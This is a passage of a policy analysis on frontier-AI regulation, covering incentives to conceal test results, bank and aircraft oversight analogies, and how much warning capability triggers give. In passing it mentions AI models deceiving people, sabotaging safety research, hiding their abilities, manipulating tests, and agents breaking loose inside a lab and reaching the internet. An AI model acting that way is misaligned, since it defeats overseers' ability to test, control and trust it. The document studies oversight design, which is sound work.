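Employees already have access, and they can reveal things a visiting evaluator wouldn't think to ask for, such as a bad result that a manager left out. But each employee may know only some of the facts, and they can lose their jobs for speaking up. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it wouldn't protect the employee from being fired for it.

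Incident reports can reveal dangers that every test missed, if the company keeps good records and reviews them. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company then had to raise its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline would not have helped with such a gap, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred.

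A penalty for false statements targets deliberate concealment. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the report that accompanies a new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the company knew, usually internal messages or a witness. The penalty doesn't cover a company that tested too little to learn that its statements were inaccurate, so it may give developers a reason to test less unless the law also sets a minimum standard for testing.

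### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. But in the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was treating it as "high" to be safe. In the framework, OpenAI commits not to release a "high" model before it has safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

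The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI again in September, argued that some of those safeguards were missing. According to Fortune, the framework requires special protections to keep a model with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra protections only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that it had tried to make this clear in the safety document released with the model.

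OpenAI may have meant that all along. But it decided what its rule meant in the same document that announced a release under it. It also judged whether the model was autonomous enough to count. An outside assessor could have settled both questions beforehand.

No enforcement action over this release has become public. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 makes a safety framework enforceable and forbids misleading statements about compliance with it. However, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the state would have to prove that OpenAI breached a sentence that the company wrote and now calls ambiguous. In contract cases, courts may read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks.

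If the law punishes only broken promises, companies might promise less. Mowshowitz found no firm commitments in Anthropic's February 2026 policy and wondered whether the company had left them out to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The remedy is for the state to set minimum requirements for what a framework must contain, as California's November recommendations would.

### When concealment pays

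Suppose a company has a test result that would delay a release, and considers hiding it. Let *G* be what it gains from releasing early, *d* the probability that someone finds out, and *P* the penalty if they do. The company can expect to gain from hiding the result if *G* is greater than *d* × *P*.

Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual turnover, would gain $200 million by releasing a model 30 days early, and faces a 25 percent chance of detection. The penalties below are the legal maximums, and the FRONTIER Act penalty is calculated for a single violation that lasts a year.

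| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | $75 million | 67 percent |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | $365 million | $91 million | 55 percent |

Under all three, the company would profit from hiding the result. Under SB 53 it would profit even if it were certain to be caught, because it would keep $199 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million, or 8 percent of the company's turnover, to deter it.

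A higher chance of detection can substitute for a higher penalty. If evaluators inside the company raised that chance to 75 percent, any penalty above $267 million would be enough, and the European and proposed federal maximums both exceed that. Enforcement therefore needs both evaluators and penalties. METR's team at Anthropic may detect a great deal, but its findings don't lead to fines, and SB 53 provides few ways to detect the violations it penalizes.

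With daily fines, a company would pay less if its violation were detected sooner. If an inspector discovered the violation after 30 days, the FRONTIER Act's fine would be at most $30 million, far below the gain from the violation. Linking the fine to that gain would avoid this problem.

This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and employees who resign, all of which make concealment less attractive. It also applies only to a company that knows it is hiding something. The failures in most of the cases above were not knowing concealment, and a larger fine would not have revealed the missing transcripts or the gap in the classifier.

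### No valid outside test, no release

Under current rules, a developer can generally go ahead when a test is missing or inconclusive. A default rule would reverse this by barring the developer from releasing a model until a qualified outsider had completed a valid test.

For the invented company, 30 days are worth $200 million, or about $6.7 million a day. Today it loses nothing while an evaluator waits for access or answers. Under a default rule, each day of waiting costs it $6.7 million, so it has good reason to hand over the model early, answer questions quickly and pay for enough assessors.

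Violations also become easier to detect, because anyone can see that a company has released a model without a certificate, while catching a hidden test result requires finding a document inside the company. With *d* close to 1, the penalty only has to exceed the gain, whereas at a 25 percent chance of detection it had to be four times as large. A fine of $1 million a day would still be too small, since the company would pay it and keep $5.7 million. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order would be enough, and so would a court order to stop.

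The FRONTIER Act already contains a default rule for disclosure. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement listing its address, main owners and contacts. The fine is $10,000 a day. Congress could require a favorable outside assessment in the same way. Because that requirement would apply to developing and operating a model, it would also cover models like Anthropic's Model 2, which a rule about release would miss.

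The law or the regulator would have to specify which version of the model a valid test must cover, how much effort the testers must make, how long the result stays valid and what score counts as a pass. Otherwise a company could get its certificate by testing a weaker version than the one it runs. An evaluator with inside access could guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the model on the company's servers.

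A default rule also makes a lenient assessor more valuable to the developer. Suppose that leniency wins an assessor a $20 million contract, and that its license is worth $100 million in future business. Leniency is then profitable if the chance of losing the license is below 20 percent. The developer, which saves $6.7 million for each day of delay it avoids, could afford to offer far more than $20 million. The case for letting the government assign assessors is therefore much stronger once a release depends on their approval. The case for a deadline is also much stronger, because a shortage of assessors would delay releases. If an assessor missed the deadline, the regulator could send a second one or allow a limited release, without treating the missed deadline as a pass.

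## What bank capital rules and aircraft certification show

Banks and aircraft makers have worked for decades under rules like those lawmakers now propose for AI. American bank regulators have used preset triggers since the early 1990s. Regulators in both industries let companies do some of the measuring themselves.

### Capital tiers for American banks

Between 1980 and 1994, about 2,900 American banks and savings institutions closed or needed financial help. Critics accused regulators of letting failing banks stay open too long, and in 1991 Congress limited regulators' freedom to wait. Under the new rules, known as prompt corrective action, regulators must treat a bank more strictly as its capital falls. Capital is the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. The owners of a weak bank have a reason to gamble, because they keep any profit while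 the government's deposit insurance fund bears most of any loss.

The rules sort banks into five tiers. The table shows two of the main ratios. The risk-weighted ratio counts safe assets at less than their full value, while the leverage ratio does not adjust for risk. The figures are the current ones in *Capital measures and capital categories* on eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. The duties come from *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC (which insures deposits), the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

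| Tier | Capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | Nothing extra |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | No deposits through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | No dividends, limited growth, a plan to restore capital |
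| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | Also limits on executives' pay and usually an order to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Any, if tangible equity is 2 percent of assets or less | Closure, usually within 90 days |

A bank that falls short on any one measure drops to the lower tier, and the mandatory duties apply at once, without an official having to decide. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, which gives it a leverage ratio of 5 percent. If it loses $15 million on bad loans, the ratio falls to about 3.6 percent and the bank must stop paying dividends. If it loses another $17 million, the ratio falls below 2 percent and regulators normally have to close it.

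The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, covers January 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 banks fell into the bottom three tiers. Of these, 270 failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. At the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 were open, had adequate capital and were off the regulators' list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without entering the bottom three tiers.

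The rules did little to make failures cheaper. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at banks that had passed through the lower tiers and 29.1 percent at the 25 that hadn't. Once GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the difference was 1 to 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison leaves out any failures that the rules prevented, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers. Still, Congress had hoped to avoid losses in the vast majority of failures.

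The main problem was that a bank's capital drops only when the bank records its losses, which happens after the loans have gone bad. The inspectors general found that examiners gave failing banks one of the two worst overall ratings a median of 275 days before failure, while banks became undercapitalized a median of only 107 days before. Of 108 failed banks in one part of the review, 20 fell straight from the top two tiers to the bottom, though Congress had expected banks to move down one tier at a time.

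Other figures showed trouble earlier. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, against 1 percent at healthy ones, according to GAO. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. These banks had crossed the 2 percent line an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University, if measured in an alternative way that accounts for bad assets. Cole and White estimate that closing them on time could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the total cost.

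The same weakness reappeared in 2023. GAO found that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital in 2022. Both failed the following March, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion. GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider additional triggers. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), it asked Congress to add triggers based on signs such as poor management and interest rate risk. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

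A capability trigger can take effect earlier than a bank capital trigger, because evaluators can measure what a model could do before anyone uses it to cause harm. Incident triggers, like capital triggers, usually respond to damage that has already begun. But bank regulators have two advantages that AI regulators lack. Banks all report in dollars, so a 2 percent capital ratio means roughly the same thing at every bank. Regulators can also learn from hundreds of bank failures. GAO could estimate, for example, that a typical increase in bad loans (one standard deviation) raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Nobody can similarly estimate how much a higher score on a virology test raises the chance that a model will contribute to harm.

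Even with these advantages, Congress chose a trigger that came too late, and the thresholds stayed the same from 1992 until after the crisis. People who draft AI rules should expect some of their thresholds to be wrong and decide in advance how to correct them.

### Banks that model their own risk

The risk weights in those ratios are a closer parallel to AI developers testing their own models. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, large banks may use their own statistical models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital the bank needs. At a basic requirement of 8 percent, €100 million of loans with a risk weight of 100 percent require €8 million of capital. If the bank's estimates lower the weight to 50 percent, the same loans require €4 million.

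Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined what happened when Germany introduced this approach. Because the change came in stages, they could use data on individual loans to compare those under the banks' own models with those under the older approach. The banks systematically underreported risk. The working paper version puts actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point above predicted rates, so if a model predicted 15 defaults among 1,000 loans, there would be 20 to 25. Loans under the banks' models had higher default and loss rates than the others, yet they carried significantly lower risk weights.

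The underreporting was worse at banks that gained more from it, which shouldn't happen if the mistakes were honest. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier. Honest mistakes could still explain some of the underreporting, because default is hard to predict. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn and colleagues conclude that banks "optimized" the system to lower their capital requirements, and they argue that sophisticated rules can backfire when strategic behavior is hard to detect.

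A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), reports that large banks often used their freedom in this way, though less so when there was more distance between banks and their supervisors. The same three economists wrote both works, so the review is not independent confirmation. Separate evidence about banks' ordinary accounts comes from *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which found that American banks often revised their financial statements right after an examination. Such revisions can explain up to half of the decline in a failing bank's capital ratio over its last five years. Accounts are not risk models, but in both cases banks looked healthier by their own measurements than they were.

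An AI developer that estimates its own model's risk has a similar incentive to choose favorable assumptions, but this would be harder to detect. Loans default within a few years, so economists could compare many forecasts with what happened, but catastrophes are too rare to check forecasts this way.

Behn and colleagues favor simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which a bank can't improve by adjusting its risk model. But the leverage ratio treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank subject to it alone would have a reason to choose the risky loan. American regulators therefore require banks to meet both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted ratio. Regulators could add a similar check for AI by requiring an outside test of every model above a compute threshold, however low the developer's own estimate of the risk.

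### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Airlines can't fly a new aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the certification work on its behalf, so Boeing, for example, pays some of the people who represent the regulator. Amodei has compared today's AI with airplanes, so it matters how well this delegation works.

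The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after six minutes, killing 157. On both flights, software that relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

A House committee investigated for 18 months and published its conclusions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee blamed five factors: pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation" among Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. When the committee's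 leaders announced the report, they quoted its finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Democratic staff wrote the report and identified delegation as only one of several causes. The FAA had also relied on delegation for decades while flying became very safe. The crashes therefore suggest that delegation becomes dangerous when the company is in a hurry and the regulator doesn't check the delegated work closely enough, not that it always fails.

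Employees of AI developers already do most of the testing, usually without any duty to a regulator. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would at least work for someone else, although the developer would still choose them. Boeing's example suggests that even with verifiers, the government needs people who understand the work well enough to notice when a verifier has missed something.

Aircraft designs change slowly, which should make the FAA's job easier than an AI regulator's. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the committee's preliminary findings, describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of the 737. The 737 first flew in 1967, so a new version appeared about once every four years. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 in about half a year. Despite its long experience with the 737, the FAA approved a version with a fatal software flaw. An AI regulator would face the same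 danger whenever a developer called a new model a minor update, so a rule should require new tests when a model's abilities change, whatever the developer calls it.

No preset rule grounded the MAX after the first crash, and the FAA let it keep flying until after the second. Many crashes have nothing to do with the aircraft's design, so grounding every type after any crash would be excessive. A narrower rule could ground a new type after a crash until the manufacturer shows that the design was probably not at fault. OpenAI's 2026 stopping rule for training runs similarly puts the burden of proof on the developer.

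### Where the bank rules did limit delay

Prompt corrective action worked best at the bottom tier, where officials had the least discretion. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 117 banks became critically undercapitalized. Regulators closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, according to the inspectors general. One quarter before failure, the median failed bank had capital worth 1.76 percent of its assets. Between 1980 and 1994 the figure had been minus 1.03 percent, so the typical failing bank already owed more than it owned.

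Regulators said the clear line helped because state officials and bankers could easily understand it, and because it gave state officials support when they faced pressure to wait. The rule allows delay only if the bank's regulator and the FDIC agree and record their reasons. An AI rule could copy this by making a halt the default and requiring two agencies to justify any exception in writing. Even so, some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. The same could happen in AI, where a few very large companies build the most capable models.

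A strict deadline is of limited use if the measurement that triggers it is wrong. Prompt closure of failing banks did not prevent losses, because the banks often reported capital they did not have. When independent advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks for immediate sale, the median value was 36 percent below what the banks had reported.

The rules worked worst at the early stage, where officials had the most discretion. In 1991, GAO proposed that the first tripwire respond to unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. Congress initially told regulators to set numerical standards for earnings and asset quality, and required them to act against banks that fell short. In 1994, after complaints about the burden, it dropped the requirement for numbers and let regulators issue guidelines instead, which they rarely used. From 2006 to early 2010, the regulator of national banks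 demanded plans from 21 institutions under the guidelines, and the other agencies used them even less.

Examiners had often seen the problems but found it hard to restrain a bank that was still profitable. GAO found that supervisors started work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. Most AI laws and bills have the same weakness, because they leave early, preventive restrictions to the judgment of the developer or an official. The banking record suggests that at least some of those restrictions, such as an outside test or a freeze on wider release, should be mandatory while the developer still looks successful.

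At some banks, federal and state examiners take turns leading inspections, and the federal ones tend to be tougher. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to compare similar banks that happened to get a tougher or a more lenient examiner early in the crisis. Banks with tougher examiners admitted more losses and paid lower dividends, and those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. But banks with tougher examiners also lent less during the crisis, including in kinds of lending with lower default rates. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, a theoretical paper, finds that the fastest intervention isn't always the best. An AI rule that imposes restrictions quickly will stop some useful work too, and its drafters should take that into account.

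Regulators can close banks quickly partly because they have a routine for it. They almost always close a bank on a Friday, and another bank typically takes over all the deposits. The 90-day deadline gives the FDIC and possible buyers time to prepare. Regulators have no such routine for a widely used AI model, so an official who wants to halt one has to worry about the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. Lawmakers could make a halt easier to order by requiring developers to keep an earlier, safer model ready as a replacement.

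## How much warning a trigger gives

An AI trigger can go off too late, as the capital triggers did at many American banks. After a model reaches the trigger, people need time to notice, confirm the result, decide what to do and install safeguards, and developers keep building better models in the meantime.

### The arithmetic

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, and the dangerous level is *R* times the trigger level, so that *R* expresses the buffer as a ratio. Models get from one level to the other in log2(*R*) doublings: one if *R* is 2, two if it is 4, three if it is 8. That takes *D* × log2(*R*) months. If *L* is the total delay in months between a model reaching the trigger and the safeguards working, the margin is

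*D* × log2(*R*) − *L*

If the margin is negative, models reach the dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready. The smallest adequate buffer makes the margin zero, which gives *R* = 2^(*L*/*D*).

METR's time horizons provide two values of *D*. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These figures are only illustrative, because a time horizon does not measure danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model could do well on them while knowing little about viruses.

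| Total delay (*L*) | Buffer needed if capability doubles every 7 months | Buffer needed if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

The last figure is so large because doubling the delay squares the buffer. Suppose danger began at a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. With a 12-month delay and the faster trend, the trigger would have to be set at about 17 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already reach up to 27 hours. With a 24-month delay, the trigger would have to be set at about 1.6 hours. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, when METR measured its time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

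A fixed buffer also gives less warning when progress speeds up. Drafters who relied on the seven-month trend in early 2025 might have chosen a buffer of 3.3 to get 12 months of warning. At the newer pace, the same buffer gives about six months.

A test that understates capability by half makes a trigger go off one doubling time late, which is 7 months on the older trend and 3.6 months on the newer one. For example, a trigger set at 10 hours would go off only when the model's true time horizon reached 20 hours. Drafters would have to double the buffer to make up for this. Errors of this size are plausible. ErnestScribbler found that counting the human testers' failed attempts would raise the measured time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, enough to use up one to two months of warning at the current pace. The same analysis considered a systematic error of 2.3 times, which would use up more than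 four months.

The doubling time is better established, since it moved by less than 10 percent in that analysis. But *D* is in an exponent, so even a 10 percent error matters. For a 12-month delay, an error that size would put the necessary buffer anywhere from about 8 to 13 times. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the analysis could not test for.

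Progress may be slower in other fields. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. A biology trigger may need a smaller buffer than a hacking trigger, but someone would have to measure the trend in biology to justify using one.

### How long a response takes

The delay starts with the wait for the next test. If tests are run every six months, a model could reach the trigger the day after one and go unnoticed for almost half a year. Six months is the longest gap the FRONTIER Act would allow between assessors' reports, and Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. Requiring a test of each new model before anyone uses it would remove most of this wait.

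Testing comes next, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. Broader judgments take longer; METR's finding on automated research at Anthropic took 16 weeks.

The decision can be quick if a law sets deadlines. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines for withdrawing a favorable assessment and judging the developer's response add up to three weeks.

How long it takes to install safeguards depends on how much of the work is already done. Anthropic released a model that led it to warn that its next models might need ASL-3 protections, and it activated those protections about three months after the release. But it had first described that level of protection in its 2023 policy, 20 months before the activation. Karnofsky thought the work for the next level might take years.

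The delay is at most about 4 months if tests run every three months, testing takes two weeks, a decision takes three weeks and safeguards are ready to switch on. It is at most about 13 months if tests run every six months, analysis takes 16 weeks, a decision again takes three weeks and safeguards take three months to install. The 12-month row in the table is therefore realistic for a rule already in force. If lawmakers start writing the rule only when the trigger goes off, 24 months is more realistic, given how long the responses to the 2026 incidents are taking.

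Some of these steps can overlap. A developer can start installing safeguards while testers are still checking the result, provided it is willing to risk wasting the effort on a false alarm.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula is based on smooth progress, but new models arrive one at a time and some are much better than the last. Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a case from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimated 12 hours. On the seven-month trend, that improvement should have taken almost nine months, so a rule based on the trend would have lost more than six months of warning in a single release. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so a regulator would not have known how much warning was left.

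The size of the buffer can also mislead. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human working time, so the formula suits the levels that matter now better than it would have suited those of a few years ago.

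Capabilities can also combine. Suppose the danger from a model depends on its hacking skill multiplied by its ability to work unattended, and each doubles every seven months. A regulator who tracks them separately, with a buffer of 4 on each, expects 14 months of warning. But the product doubles every three and a half months, so it is four times as high after seven. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's reading of its own framework depended on such a combination. A test of one agent also may not show what many can do together.

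If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time gets shorter. METR found in its review of Anthropic that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

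Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 20 percent less time than the one before. A tenfold buffer then gives a little over nine months of warning, down from 12. All the doublings together, however many there are, take less than 18 months (3.6 ÷ 0.2), so a trigger that went off today could not give 24 months of warning, no matter how far above it the dangerous level was. The 20 percent is invented, and real progress would run into physical limits at some point, but a rule with a long response time could fail well before that.

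The last problem is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against building such systems, list two cases in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name. By March 2026, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability in Mythos comparable to a national government's, and in May, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. If a company uses a model internally for three months before the test that a release rule requires, the margin shrinks by those three months. A trigger for dangers of this kind has to apply during training or at the first internal use.

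### Lower triggers and better forecasts

The simplest way to get more warning is to lower the trigger. Halving the trigger adds one doubling time of warning, so at the current pace another year of warning requires a trigger about ten times lower. A lower trigger also causes more false alarms and gets less support from skeptics.

A high trigger gives little warning. ptd proposes that companies devote 25 percent of their compute to safety at a trigger only 5 index points below the forecast level for AI that outperforms top experts. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, companies would have about three and a half months to move that compute and get useful results from it.

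A rule could also depend on forecasts instead of a fixed capability level. It would apply once forecasters see a large enough chance that models will reach the dangerous level within *L* months. If progress sped up, the forecast date would move closer and the rule would apply earlier, without anyone having to amend it. Drafters would still have to decide how large the chance must be. A rule that applies only when the chance is above 50 percent will often apply too late, so 10 or 20 percent might be a sensible threshold.

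AI companies already have some of the data, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before developers teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, so a limit based on it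 alone would miss abilities that a model gains there.

Even good forecasters give wide ranges. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than roughly 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40. Going from 15 hours to 40 takes about five months at the current pace and ten on the older trend, so a rule based on the forecast would have needed several months of extra margin just to cover the forecaster's uncertainty. Within two months, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

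A forecast is also weaker grounds than a test result for stopping a company's product, and a court might well be reluctant to accept it. A forecast seems better suited to justifying an order to prepare. The developer would have to start building safeguards on the basis of the forecast, and a later test would determine whether it had to switch them on.

### Safeguards built in advance

Preparation reduces *L* directly, which becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Each month cut from *L* still saves a full month, while halving the trigger now adds only 3.6 months of warning, down from seven. If advance work cuts the delay from 12 months to 4, the buffer needed at the current pace falls from 10 times to about 2 times. Skeptics would have to pay part of the cost of safeguards that might never be necessary, but they would face fewer false alarms because the trigger could be much closer to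 the danger.

On November 30, Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards first, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

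*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company has not promised to repeat them for later models.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period keeps a new model from certain work for a fixed time after its training, so that people can test it first. The legal "speed limit" that Amodei proposed in November is a waiting period for AI research. It would bar a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

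Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, with a 14-day wait. The wait starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei said the period might get longer.

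Fourteen days is about what METR needs for one time-horizon measurement if nothing goes wrong. Sixty to 90 days would allow time for several kinds of test and a decision, but not for an analysis as long as METR's 16-week one. Either wait ends on a set date. Unless another rule applies, the developer can then start using the model even if the tests went badly or are unfinished. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

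annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a stricter design. Before using any version of a covered model internally for anything except safety testing, a developer would have to send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights and then wait. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or groups of agents, take longer to find. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

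The developer could keep training the model during the wait. According to the post, banning this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also let better methods accumulate during the pause, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

A waiting period gives testers time and also slows the research that shortens the doubling time. Two analyses estimate by how much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both use models of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, so their estimates are not independent.

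| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide ranges. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

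The effects are small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9 percent in 14 days, 46 percent in 60 days and 77 percent in 90 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months ago to help with AI research. At the current pace, the newest models would have time horizons almost six times as long as those of models trained nine months earlier.

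## Whether conditional rules can satisfy people who expect powerful AI soon

A delay of a few weeks is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years. The mathematician Olle Häggström calculated the total delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and AI makes no progress during each wait, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions optimistic.

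Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the commitments might not be ready in time, and also conceded that the framework probably couldn't be conservative enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

The earlier calculation about testing errors helps explain why. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 10,000. No current test could show that the probability is below that, so the safeguards would always apply and the rule would no longer be conditional. Someone who thinks a miss could lead to human extinction will put the ratio even higher.

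Some critics would accept a conditional rule that takes effect at a lower capability level, while others think no known safeguard would be adequate.

### Earlier triggers

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants a rule that takes effect well before a model is dangerous. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that it may be too late to intervene once a model can copy itself or evade control. Wagman says the United States and China should agree on earlier warning signs, such as rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual increases in computing. If the signs showed that models were approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

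This is still an if-then commitment, with a wide buffer and several triggers. It should satisfy critics whose only complaint is that rules take effect too late. But somebody has to judge whether safeguards are keeping up, and a government whose companies are ahead would have a reason to say the safeguards are adequate. Several of Wagman's signs had arguably appeared when the article came out in September 2026, so if the pact had been in force, the parties might already have been arguing about a pause.

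### Triggers that models may already have crossed

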